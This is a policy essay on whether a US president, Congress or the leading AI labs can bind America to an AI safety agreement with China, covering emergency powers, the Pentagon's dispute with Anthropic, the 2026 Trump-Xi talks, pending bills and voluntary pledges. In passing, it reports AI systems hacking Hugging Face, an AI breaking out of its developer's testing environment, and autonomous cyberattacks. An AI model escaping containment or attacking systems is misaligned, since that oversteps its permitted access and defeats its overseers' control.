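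Emergency economic powers have a similar gap. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, a president who declares an emergency over a threat from abroad can block or regulate transactions in which foreigners have an interest. That would cover a foreign customer renting American computing power. It would be much harder to apply the act to a domestic training run, and the courts might not accept so broad a reading. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act did not authorise the tariffs Trump had imposed under it.

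The Defense Production Act of 1950 does apply at home. It empowers the president to make companies put government orders first and to collect information about industries that matter to national defence. Joe Biden used the second power in October 2023, when he ordered developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and the results of their safety tests. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, but a president who needs labs to disclose what they are doing could still use it as a model. It would be harder to use the act to force labs to do less, because Congress wrote it to get companies to produce more for the government, sooner. The act also lets the president allocate materials and facilities for national defence. A lawyer might stretch that provision to take computing power away from training, but nobody has tested this in court.

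The government can also attach conditions to its own purchases. Patell and Guest note that four labs, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, won Pentagon awards worth up to $200 million. One of those contracts led to the first serious dispute over whether a president can compel a frontier lab.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic sold its Claude models to the Pentagon on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In early 2026 the Pentagon insisted on being free to use the models for any lawful purpose. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until February 27 to accept. If it refused, he might use the Defense Production Act to make it comply, or declare it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary could use to sabotage American systems. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, because one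 treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

Anthropic refused. On the day of the deadline, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he was designating the company a supply-chain risk. He never used the Defense Production Act. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the Pentagon.

Anthropic sued in two courts, because the Pentagon had relied on two procurement laws. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order and one of the designations. She found that the government was probably punishing Anthropic for disagreeing in public, which the First Amendment forbids. On April 8, a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. Together, the rulings let the Pentagon keep Anthropic out of its own contracts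 for the time being, but allowed other agencies to go on buying from it.

Neither ruling was final, and the dispute is an imperfect comparison for a safety agreement, since the government wanted a company to loosen its limits. Still, a foreign government can learn from it that a lab with other customers can refuse a president's demand and survive, and that a court may intervene quickly if the punishment looks like retaliation. The courts were more willing to let the Pentagon choose its own suppliers. None of the measures restricted what Anthropic could train.

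The Pentagon also needed only one capable supplier to accept its terms, and it found another the same day. A president who has promised a slowdown needs every leading developer to take part, so signing up OpenAI would not make up for another lab that kept going.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump tested the presidential approach in 2026 by dealing with Xi directly. They met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The press reported no treaty or new law accompanying what they agreed on AI.

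The business leaders who joined the American delegation to Beijing came mainly from companies that sell hardware. Jensen Huang of Nvidia joined late and Tim Cook of Apple was also there, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Elon Musk went too. The talks covered shared safety standards, but the two governments signed no agreement on them, and the US trade representative said afterwards that chip export controls had not come up. Bessent said, however, that the countries would set up some kind of protocol for AI safety, and that this was possible only because the United States was ahead, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. Anthropic published a call for stricter export controls during the summit.

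On September 20, Bessent proposed the protocol to Chinese officials in Manhattan, under which each country would alert the other to serious AI incidents. The Americans again left chip controls out of the proposal (Stanciuc, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, 2026). Xi arrived in Washington three days later. Sam Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk attended the state dinner, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026).

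The White House published its fact sheet late on September 25. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, lists the results:

- a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, to meet again by November
- a "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents"
- an agreement to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term

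China's Foreign Ministry confirmed the incident channel and the November dialogue in a one-page statement with little detail, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The ministry also announced that the two militaries would sign a memorandum on crisis communications. *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-U.S. ties* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, describes the mood more than the terms. In it, Xi urges the two countries to use their respective strengths in AI "rather than guard against each other", which reads like a complaint about chip controls.

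The two governments promised to talk and to warn each other, but not to limit training, test models to a common standard or allow inspections. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, write that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Officials had not said publicly what would count as an incident. By mid-November they also had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

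Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent added that the two sides expected to share methods for testing models (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards he instead announced an agreement between Trump and Xi that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" made by AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions autonomously. This goes beyond Biden and Xi's November 2024 agreement that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. But by late November neither government had explained how the new understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

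This result falls well short of a safety agreement that companies must carry out, but it does support part of the presidential view. In a few months, two leaders set up a dialogue and an incident channel between rival powers while the American AI industry was arguing in public about nearly everything. No company could veto these steps, mainly because they required so little of companies.

That may change the first time someone needs the channel. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. If a similar attack hit a Chinese company, Washington could warn Beijing promptly only if the lab responsible reported it. A president could make labs report such incidents by using the Defense Production Act, as Biden did. Without such an order, the US government depends on companies to report their own incidents voluntarily.

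### Matching powers to promises

The president's powers vary a great deal with the promise. The table gives a rough judgment for five things another country might ask for.

| Promise | Most relevant power | Can the president deliver it if companies object? |
|---|---|---|
| Humans take part in major military decisions | Command of the armed forces | Yes |
| More or fewer chip exports | Export licences | Yes, unless Congress intervenes |
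| Warnings about incidents inside labs | Defense Production Act | Probably |
| Outside tests before a model's release | Conditions on government contracts | Only at labs that want the contracts |
| A limit on training at home | No statute written for the purpose | Doubtful |

In the invented case of countries A and B, the chipmaker wrecked A's promise by withholding its sales records. An American president could make those records a condition of every export licence, so that the chipmaker could no longer block an agreement and only the labs would need persuading. It would be much harder to make a lab slow down if it refused. Zuckerberg rejected the need for a coordinated slowdown in September, and Trump has no obvious legal means of making Meta join one. The president's existing powers are therefore stronger over the chipmakers, whose sales affect the pace of AI indirectly, than over the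 labs that set it.

A president must also want to use these powers. On the morning of his September meeting with Xi, Trump wrote of AI that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that the Justice Department was enough of a guardrail. Two days earlier, he had told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Even within the administration, officials took different positions. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, notes that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was proposing a formal channel with China that same week. In November, Bessent played down differences over chip restrictions between the Treasury and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, though he had voiced those differences himself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

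A president who is close to one group of companies may decline to use a power that hurts them, and a foreign government then has little reason to care that the power exists. Huang travelled with Trump, dined with Xi and won the H200 decision, but Nvidia's influence doesn't explain the record very well. Looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September, and Nvidia wanted to sell, so a president who simply did what Nvidia asked could have satisfied both. Instead the administration kept chips out of the AI talks and tightened the rules in November, four days after Huang's resignation, which PBS News' *What we know after Jensen Huang's resignation as Nvidia's CEO* (2026) dates to November 12. The administration may have been ready to act anyway, or the scandal may have made it politically easier to cross Nvidia. In either case, Beijing could not have predicted the outcome from the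 president's legal powers.

Patell and Guest argue that even if rivals believe a president means well now, they may expect those intentions to change as officials come and go, or as AI gives the United States so much power that restraint looks like a waste. Public promises can reassure rivals when leaders would suffer for breaking them. But Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to gain from it. They are writing about a promise not to threaten other countries' survival, which could be enormously tempting to break. The problem should be milder for a promise to report incidents, which would be less tempting to break, but it would be serious for a pause that the next president could end with a signature.

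Defenders of the presidential view can reasonably reply that smaller promises can last without Senate approval. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 through a memorandum that never went to the Senate, and it survived changes of leader in both countries because both found it useful. A channel for AI incidents could last for the same reason, and it might build habits that make larger agreements possible.

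They can also argue that a president has more influence than the office's legal powers suggest. Large companies need export licences, government contracts, merger approvals and permits for data centres, so most will go along with a president's request without checking whether the law requires it. Nvidia gave up part of its H20 revenue to get its licences. Most of the leading labs have already asked for some coordination, so the president might have to press only one or two holdouts. This is plausible, and a first agreement may work this way, but such pressure works best on companies that want something from the government. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than accept terms it disliked, and a lab that expected to take the lead while its rivals paused would have a much stronger reason to hold out.

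## The view that only an act of Congress can bind the firms

An act of Congress would apply to a lab whether or not it wanted anything from the government. OpenAI and Anthropic offered in September to let outside evaluators in, but an agreement that covers only volunteers leaves out the companies that other countries would worry about most. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, made this argument the day after the labs endorsed a slowdown. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), he welcomed the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but wrote that only legislation could make them "a requirement of all companies". Congress can also fine a company that refuses, give inspectors the right to enter its data centres, and pay the inspectors.

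People who hold this view expect a statute to outlast the president who signs it. Laws are hard to repeal because repeal, like passage, needs the approval of the House, the Senate and the president, or of two-thirds of both chambers if the president objects. Joe Biden's executive order on reporting large training runs lasted less than 15 months. The Export Control Reform Act, which Trump signed in 2018, is still the basis for export controls on chips after two changes of president.

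### Treaties and the laws that carry them out

A treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so 34 can block it if all 100 vote. The House does not vote on treaties. Both chambers can instead approve an agreement by simple majorities, as Congress does with most trade deals.

The choice between these routes can decide the result. In November 1993 the Senate voted 61 to 38 for the law approving the North American Free Trade Agreement, and the agreement took effect. A UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities received the same vote in December 2012 but failed because the Obama administration had submitted it as a treaty, which requires a two-thirds vote.

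Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, and 16 other senators have already urged Trump to negotiate a formal AI agreement with Xi, according to the committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping*. Those 17 senators make up about a quarter of the votes a treaty could need in the Senate.

American courts apply some treaties directly, but many, even after winning their two-thirds, have no effect inside the country until Congress passes implementing legislation, which requires companies and citizens to do what the agreement says. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had to review the cases of 51 Mexicans on death row because the authorities had not told them they could contact their consulate. President George W. Bush ordered state courts to comply. Texas refused, and in *Medellín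 v. Texas* (2008) the Supreme Court sided with Texas. It held that the international ruling bound the United States abroad, but that Congress had passed no law to enforce it at home and the president could not enforce it by memorandum. Texas executed José Medellín that August. This was involuntary defection in Putnam's sense, since Bush meant to keep the promise but lacked the power to do so.

A safety agreement that limits training would almost certainly need implementing legislation too. The law would have to specify which companies the agreement covers, which agency inspects them and what the penalties are. That can take time. Congress passed the law to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention about 18 months after the Senate approved the treaty.

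| Instrument | Approval it needs | Does it bind companies? | How it usually ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators voting | Often only with implementing legislation | The president gives notice |
| Agreement approved by both chambers | Majorities in both, and usually 60 senators to end debate | Yes, if the approving law says so | The president gives notice, but the law stays until Congress repeals it |
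| Statute with no agreement abroad | The same | Yes | Congress repeals it |

### State laws as a bargaining chip

The Constitution places federal statutes and treaties above state law, so Congress can override, or pre-empt, the rules states have written for AI companies. One of these is California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state.

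A foreign government has little reason to object to stricter state laws. A lab that obeys a stricter rule in California is doing more than the country promised. A real conflict would require something like a state keeping out inspectors whom the federal government had agreed to admit. Pre-emption matters to a safety agreement mainly because companies want it. One national rulebook is cheaper to follow than several, and Congress can offer it to the labs as what Putnam calls a side payment, at no cost to the Treasury.

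The federal government has opposed states' attempts to regulate frontier AI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. But Congress has refused to override state laws without replacing them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI rules from a budget bill.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed the draft Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026) reported that the override would have covered laws on how companies build AI, and that in exchange the largest developers would have faced binding federal audits. States could still have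 regulated how people use AI.

Six months later, none of the three main bills in Congress would override stronger state laws. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. It probably makes members who want to protect their own states' laws more likely to vote for the bills, but it also removes the most obvious reason for a reluctant lab to support one.

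### Two agreements that skipped the Senate

Supporters of the congressional view can point to the Paris Agreement on climate change and the Iran nuclear deal. Barack Obama concluded both without asking for a treaty vote, and Donald Trump left both.

Obama joined the Paris Agreement in September 2016 on his own authority. To make that possible, American negotiators had kept the emissions targets from being legally binding and, in the last hours of the talks, had insisted on changing one "shall" to "should". Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave. Countries could not give notice of withdrawal in the agreement's first three years and then had to wait another year, so the exit took effect on November 4, 2020, the day after the election that Trump lost. Joe Biden signed the papers to rejoin on his first day in office, and the United States returned after 107 days outside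 the agreement. Trump ordered a second exit on the first day of his second term, and it took effect in January 2026.

The Iran deal was a political commitment under which Iran limited its nuclear programme and the United States and others lifted sanctions. In March 2015, during the talks, 47 Republican senators sent Iran's leaders an open letter. Its organiser, Tom Cotton of Arkansas, warned that the next president could "revoke such an executive agreement with the stroke of a pen". Congress then gave itself a chance to reject the deal. In September, 58 senators voted to move towards rejecting it, two short of the 60 needed. The deal therefore went ahead with the support of 42 senators, whereas a treaty could have needed 67.

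Congress had not repealed its sanctions laws. Obama had only waived them, so Trump could end American participation in May 2018 by refusing to renew the waivers. International inspectors had repeatedly confirmed that Iran was within the main limits, and it did not begin to exceed them until about a year later. Boeing lost an order for 80 aircraft from Iran's national airline.

These cases show that a president can easily drop a predecessor's promise, but they don't show that a vote would have saved it. In January 2026 Trump also ordered the United States out of the 1992 UN climate convention, the parent treaty of the Paris Agreement, even though the Senate had approved the convention. The lack of a vote may also have been a symptom of weak support. Obama avoided the Senate because he expected to lose there, and agreements with that much opposition are fragile whatever their legal form.

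### Whether a vote makes a promise last

Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009) studied a more general version of this problem in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*. They asked when countries broke off alliances in violation of their terms between 1919 and 1989. They were mainly interested in whether a new leader relied on different groups in society from the previous one, as when a party backed by labour unions replaces one backed by business. This kind of change made a broken alliance more likely in countries that were not democracies, but made little difference in democracies.

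That is encouraging for any promise the United States makes, but it doesn't isolate the effect of a legislature's vote, since democracies differ from other countries in many ways. An alliance also imposes a different burden than a safety agreement would. It may draw the country into a war, but in an ordinary year it doesn't stop a company from selling its main product.

In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, Nyarko (2019) compared thousands of American agreements from 1982 to 2012 and found that those the Senate had approved as treaties stayed in force longer than executive agreements. Presidents may save the treaty process for promises they expect to last, so the Senate vote may be partly a sign of durability and only partly a cause. A foreign government can use the vote as a sign either way, because a president who won't risk one reveals something about support at home.

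*Hello, Goodbye* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2019) examines about 200 cases since 1945 of countries withdrawing from international organisations, drawn from a set of 493 organisations. Countries were more likely to leave when their preferences had diverged from those of the other members or when other countries had already left. Nationalism was not the main driver. If Washington and Beijing came to disagree about how dangerous AI is, a Senate vote from years earlier would not resolve that disagreement.

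Most treaties let a country leave lawfully. An exit clause states how much notice the country must give and sometimes what reason. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) reviewed major arms control and environmental agreements and found that none set conditions for ending the whole treaty. The clauses mostly cover withdrawal by a single country. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, for instance, a withdrawing country must explain which extraordinary events led it to leave. Other members may dispute the exit, and the United Nations still doesn't recognise North Korea's.

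When a treaty has no exit clause, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties generally allows a country to leave only if every party consents, the parties meant to allow withdrawal, or the nature of the treaty implies that they did. A fundamental change of circumstances can also justify leaving, but only under narrow conditions. Finke thinks such a change might occur if a country outside the agreement gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members.

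For an agreement that caps computing power, Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Roughly seven in ten of the 86 agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods. A short notice period makes the promise look weaker, but Finke argues that a country with no acceptable way to withdraw is more likely to cheat. If it cheats, the other members might get no warning at all.

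The Constitution does not specify who can withdraw the country from a treaty, and in practice presidents do it alone. The Senate approved the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty with the Soviet Union by 88 votes to 2 in 1972. George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal in December 2001, and Congress did not vote on it. In 2023 Congress barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress, but no court has ruled on that law.

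Implementing legislation is more durable than the treaty it implements, because it stays in force after a president withdraws from the treaty. American labs would still have to admit evaluators even if the agreement with China had collapsed. But the law works only if the executive branch enforces it. In April 2024 Congress passed an act to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the act unanimously the following January. Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it and extended the delay several times. Apple and Google, which risked enormous fines for carrying the app, restored it to their stores after the attorney general assured them in writing that they would face no penalty. The president was able to suspend the law without Congress agreeing to repeal it, and TikTok kept running for a year before a sale went through.

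### How a divided industry can stall a law

The main objection to the congressional view is that the law may never pass. A bill needs approval from a committee in each chamber, leaders willing to schedule a vote, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature. A company that dislikes the bill can block it by winning at any one of these stages. The companies' disagreements make passage harder, because lawmakers hear several incompatible ideas of a reasonable rule.

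The main safety bill of 2026 was the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan made from part of their June draft. They introduced it on July 23 with four colleagues, two from each party. One of the four, Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026).

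The text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) covers models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and its demands grow with the size of the developer:

- A large developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. It must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and hire an independent auditor every year to check that it does.
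- A very large developer has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. It must also submit to assessments by outside organisations that the Commerce Department licenses.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The plan must cover how the company decides whether to release a model and whether to use it internally.

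This would give a president much better information to share with another country, but it would not let the president promise a slowdown, because the bill sets no limit on training. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk also excludes lawful activity by the federal government, which a Chinese negotiator would surely notice.

The size threshold is another weakness. Officials could raise it but not lower it, even though the computing needed for a given capability keeps falling. The low end of the range Barnett cites is a threefold fall each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take under 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, and a new model with that capability could fall outside the law.

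The House sent the bill to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Republican Majority Leader John Thune, Republican Commerce Committee Chair Ted Cruz of Texas, and Democrat Amy Klobuchar of Minnesota were negotiating a Senate version that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026) reports that the bill would also let the government stop a model's release, allow companies to challenge that decision in federal court, and override state AI laws. The main dispute was over who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts.

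The talks lost momentum within three weeks. On September 10, Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce the bill the following week. A day later, Cantwell's concerns were public, and Gold reported disagreements over how far the bill should go. By September 29, the negotiations had stalled, and it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a bill before the November election, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. In October, Cantwell published a rival framework that gave the federal government a role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026).

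The industry's split is at most part of the explanation for this, because the reported disputes were mostly between lawmakers and Trump opposed regulation throughout. The split's clearest effect came in October, from a company that wanted a law.

On October 16 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating confidentially in Congress. Stanciuc (2026) describes the bill's terms in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The government could block a model only if the risk was foreseeable and imminent, exceeded roughly the same thresholds as in the FRONTIER Act, and came from a bioweapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, and no other agency could suspend a model. Evaluators would register with the department but would not need a licence. The draft would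 also override some state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

The draft infuriated safety advocates. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, said that without licensing, auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic told lawmakers that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

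Anthropic had its own reason for wanting a judge to decide. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had tried to punish it for refusing a contract's terms, and a court had intervened. After that, Anthropic might well have feared giving officials the power to block its products, though requiring a judge's decision would also slow the government down when a model really was dangerous. The leak also made Anthropic, the lab that had argued hardest for regulation, look as if it was trying to weaken it, which can't have helped lawmakers who were relying on its support.

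### Where the bills stood in December

| Proposal | Who would check models | Power over releases | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent organisations | Government can block dangerous models | Trahan had revised it; Obernolte was not formally on the new version |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce secretary can block a release | Discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican |
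| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers need approval before release | Schiff introduced it on December 3 |
| Anthropic's draft | Registered evaluators, whom labs could pay | Commerce must persuade a court | Anthropic had promised a partial rewrite |

The SAFE AI Act matters most for a safety agreement. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies set and obey limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on what goes into developing them, which could presumably include computing power. If Congress passed the bill, a president could promise another country a slowdown and make Meta join it, which no existing statute clearly allows. The bill would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against other people. If the people harmed could sue,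 a president who lost interest could not stop all enforcement of the law, as Trump did with the TikTok ban.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, who outlined the bill, describe it as a minimum that states may exceed. Maloy, a Utah Republican, said it "leaves room for Utah and other states" (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

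The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the act would take effect only after 18 months. By Barnett's estimates, the computing needed for a given capability would fall in that time by a factor of between 5 and about 460. Barnett also considers the effects of such progress almost impossible to reverse, but thinks political obstacles such as the influence of AI companies can be undone. If so, a weaker law soon may be worth more than a strong one later.

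Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January has to start again. Democrats will then control Congress, but Trump can still veto what they pass. Meanwhile, without a new law, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force on AI, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. If every lab complies, supporters of presidential power will have a good example, but a refusal would give Congress a stronger argument for a statute.

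### What could break the deadlock

Defenders of the congressional view reply that Congress often looks stuck until something goes wrong. A bill to strengthen the drug laws had been stalled in Congress since 1933. In 1937 a Tennessee drug company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, and it killed more than 100 people. The bill became law in June 1938 and required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

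Something similar began to happen with AI in 2026. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that the Senate talks followed a series of cyber incidents involving frontier models, and that people close to the talks said an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of the motive. By December the incidents had led lawmakers to propose stronger bills than they had in the summer, but none had passed, even after the heads of four leading labs had asked for a slower pace. It may take a worse incident to change how lawmakers vote.

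A law that Congress passes after a disaster may not be the one that other countries need. When the tanker *Exxon Valdez* spilled 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska in March 1989, Congress had been arguing about oil spill liability for more than a decade. One of the main disputes was whether a federal law and the accompanying international agreements should override the states' own rules. After the spill, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990 without a single vote against the final text. The act made shipping companies pay more and left the states free to be stricter. But the spill also made the United States less willing to accept a common rule with other countries. Congress declined to join the international agreements, which set lower limits on liability and would have overridden state law, and they never took effect in that form.

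## The view that the leading companies must commit themselves

Companies can act before a disaster and without waiting for legislators to vote. On September 12, 2026, the day he asked the industry to slow down, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company. By November, Anthropic had begun working with them, and Congress still had not passed a safety bill.

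People who hold the third view think that a promise about frontier AI is only as reliable as the companies' willingness to keep it, so the companies should make it themselves. Their small number makes this easier, and leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia sat around one table at the White House on September 29. The companies also know what is feasible, whereas officials would struggle to write a limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their own successors, because that work happens inside the labs.

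The best precedent is probably nuclear power. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which they fund and which inspects their plants. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of it *Hostages of Each Other*, because an accident at one plant would hurt every company that owned a reactor. After regulators found operators asleep at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and shut it down, the institute told the utility's board that its management had failed, and the top executives soon left. But a government regulator backed the institute. The utilities were also local monopolies, so they could help one another without losing customers.

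Amodei thinks a good example can also spread among competitors, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he describes how this works in hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. It is plausible that practices spread this way when they attract engineers and cost little, but less plausible that a delay would if it hands customers to a rival.

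### Four proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes starting with verification. Every frontier lab would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the same kind of access as employees, including offices, badges and company laptops (ABC News, *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, 2026). The evaluators would check whether the lab follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Banks already work with government supervisors on site. Anthropic publishes hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reads this as an admission that a long report may still be incomplete.

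If evaluators reported that a lab was moving too fast, the lab could still carry on. Their main use is to let competitors trust one another enough to agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. Amodei wants the labs in democratic countries to make such agreements next. Governments would then negotiate with China. He expects a ban on using AI to make biological weapons to be the easiest to agree on, and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement to be among the hardest.

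Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind favours a standards body, probably with industry funding. Stockbrokers in the United States have one, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority. Its members fund it and a government agency supervises it. It writes rules, inspects firms and can fine or expel them. A similar body for AI could update its tests much faster than Congress amends a statute. However, a broker that the authority expels generally can't go on dealing with the public, whereas a lab that left an AI standards body could carry on as before unless a law made membership compulsory.

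Elon Musk wants competitors to test each new model for a week or two before its release. Rival labs have the skill to find faults and a strong incentive to look for them. OpenAI and Anthropic tried something like this in 2025, when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models, although those models were already public. A competitor would also gain from delaying a release, so someone neutral would have to decide which objections counted. The review would come too late for some dangers, since several of the worst incidents of 2026 happened while labs were still testing their models.

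Jensen Huang and Mark Zuckerberg think each company should judge for itself when a model is ready, and Zuckerberg adds that the company will face liability if the model does harm. This approach needs no coordination, but it gives a foreign government no agreement to sign. Courts order compensation after the harm is done, and a company can't pay more than it is worth. The takeover of the internet that Amodei fears could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which only a few companies in the world could pay for.

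### What earlier pledges achieved

In July 2023 Joe Biden's White House announced eight voluntary commitments by seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies, including Nvidia and IBM, joined that September, and Apple joined in 2024. Among other things, they promised to have their own staff and outside experts test models for dangers before release, to protect unreleased model weights (the trained parameters) from theft, and to publish what their models could and could not do.

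Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on their public disclosures. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over half. The average for protecting model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights, since there are good reasons to keep security measures quiet, but outsiders couldn't check, and neither could a foreign government.

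Sixteen companies made firmer promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The signatories included Samsung, Nvidia and the Chinese lab Zhipu. Each promised that by the next summit, in February 2025, it would publish a safety framework setting out which risks it would consider intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

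By METR's count, 12 of the 20 companies had published a framework by March 2025. One of these, from Musk's xAI, was a draft that applied only to models the company was not yet developing. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) graded the 12 documents against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. The criteria are demanding, and a low score does not mean that a company broke its word, because the companies had promised to write frameworks but had made no promise about their quality. The grades are also weak evidence of whether the companies follow what they wrote.

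Several companies have since loosened their own rules or fallen behind on them:

- In March 2025 Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available weeks before it published a safety report on the model. Sixty British parliamentarians later accused it of breaking its Seoul promises, which Google denied.
- In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable ones.
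- In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the central promise of its 2023 policy, to stop training more capable models if its safety measures could not keep up. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that it made little sense to bind itself alone while competitors raced ahead.

OpenAI and Anthropic gave essentially the same reason, that keeping a promise puts a company at too great a disadvantage when a competitor has not made it. Anthropic's change is more telling because the company was known for being careful and still decided that it could not stop alone. Seven months later, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down together.

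### Sacks's challenge and the White House accord

On September 12, David Sacks challenged the labs to slow down without waiting for the government, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Sacks was no longer White House AI adviser but still helped to lead the president's council of science advisers. He wrote that labs that did not want superintelligence could simply agree among themselves not to make it. He opposed replacing product liability with an approval process for new models, and he opposed any waiver of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". He also questioned METR's independence.

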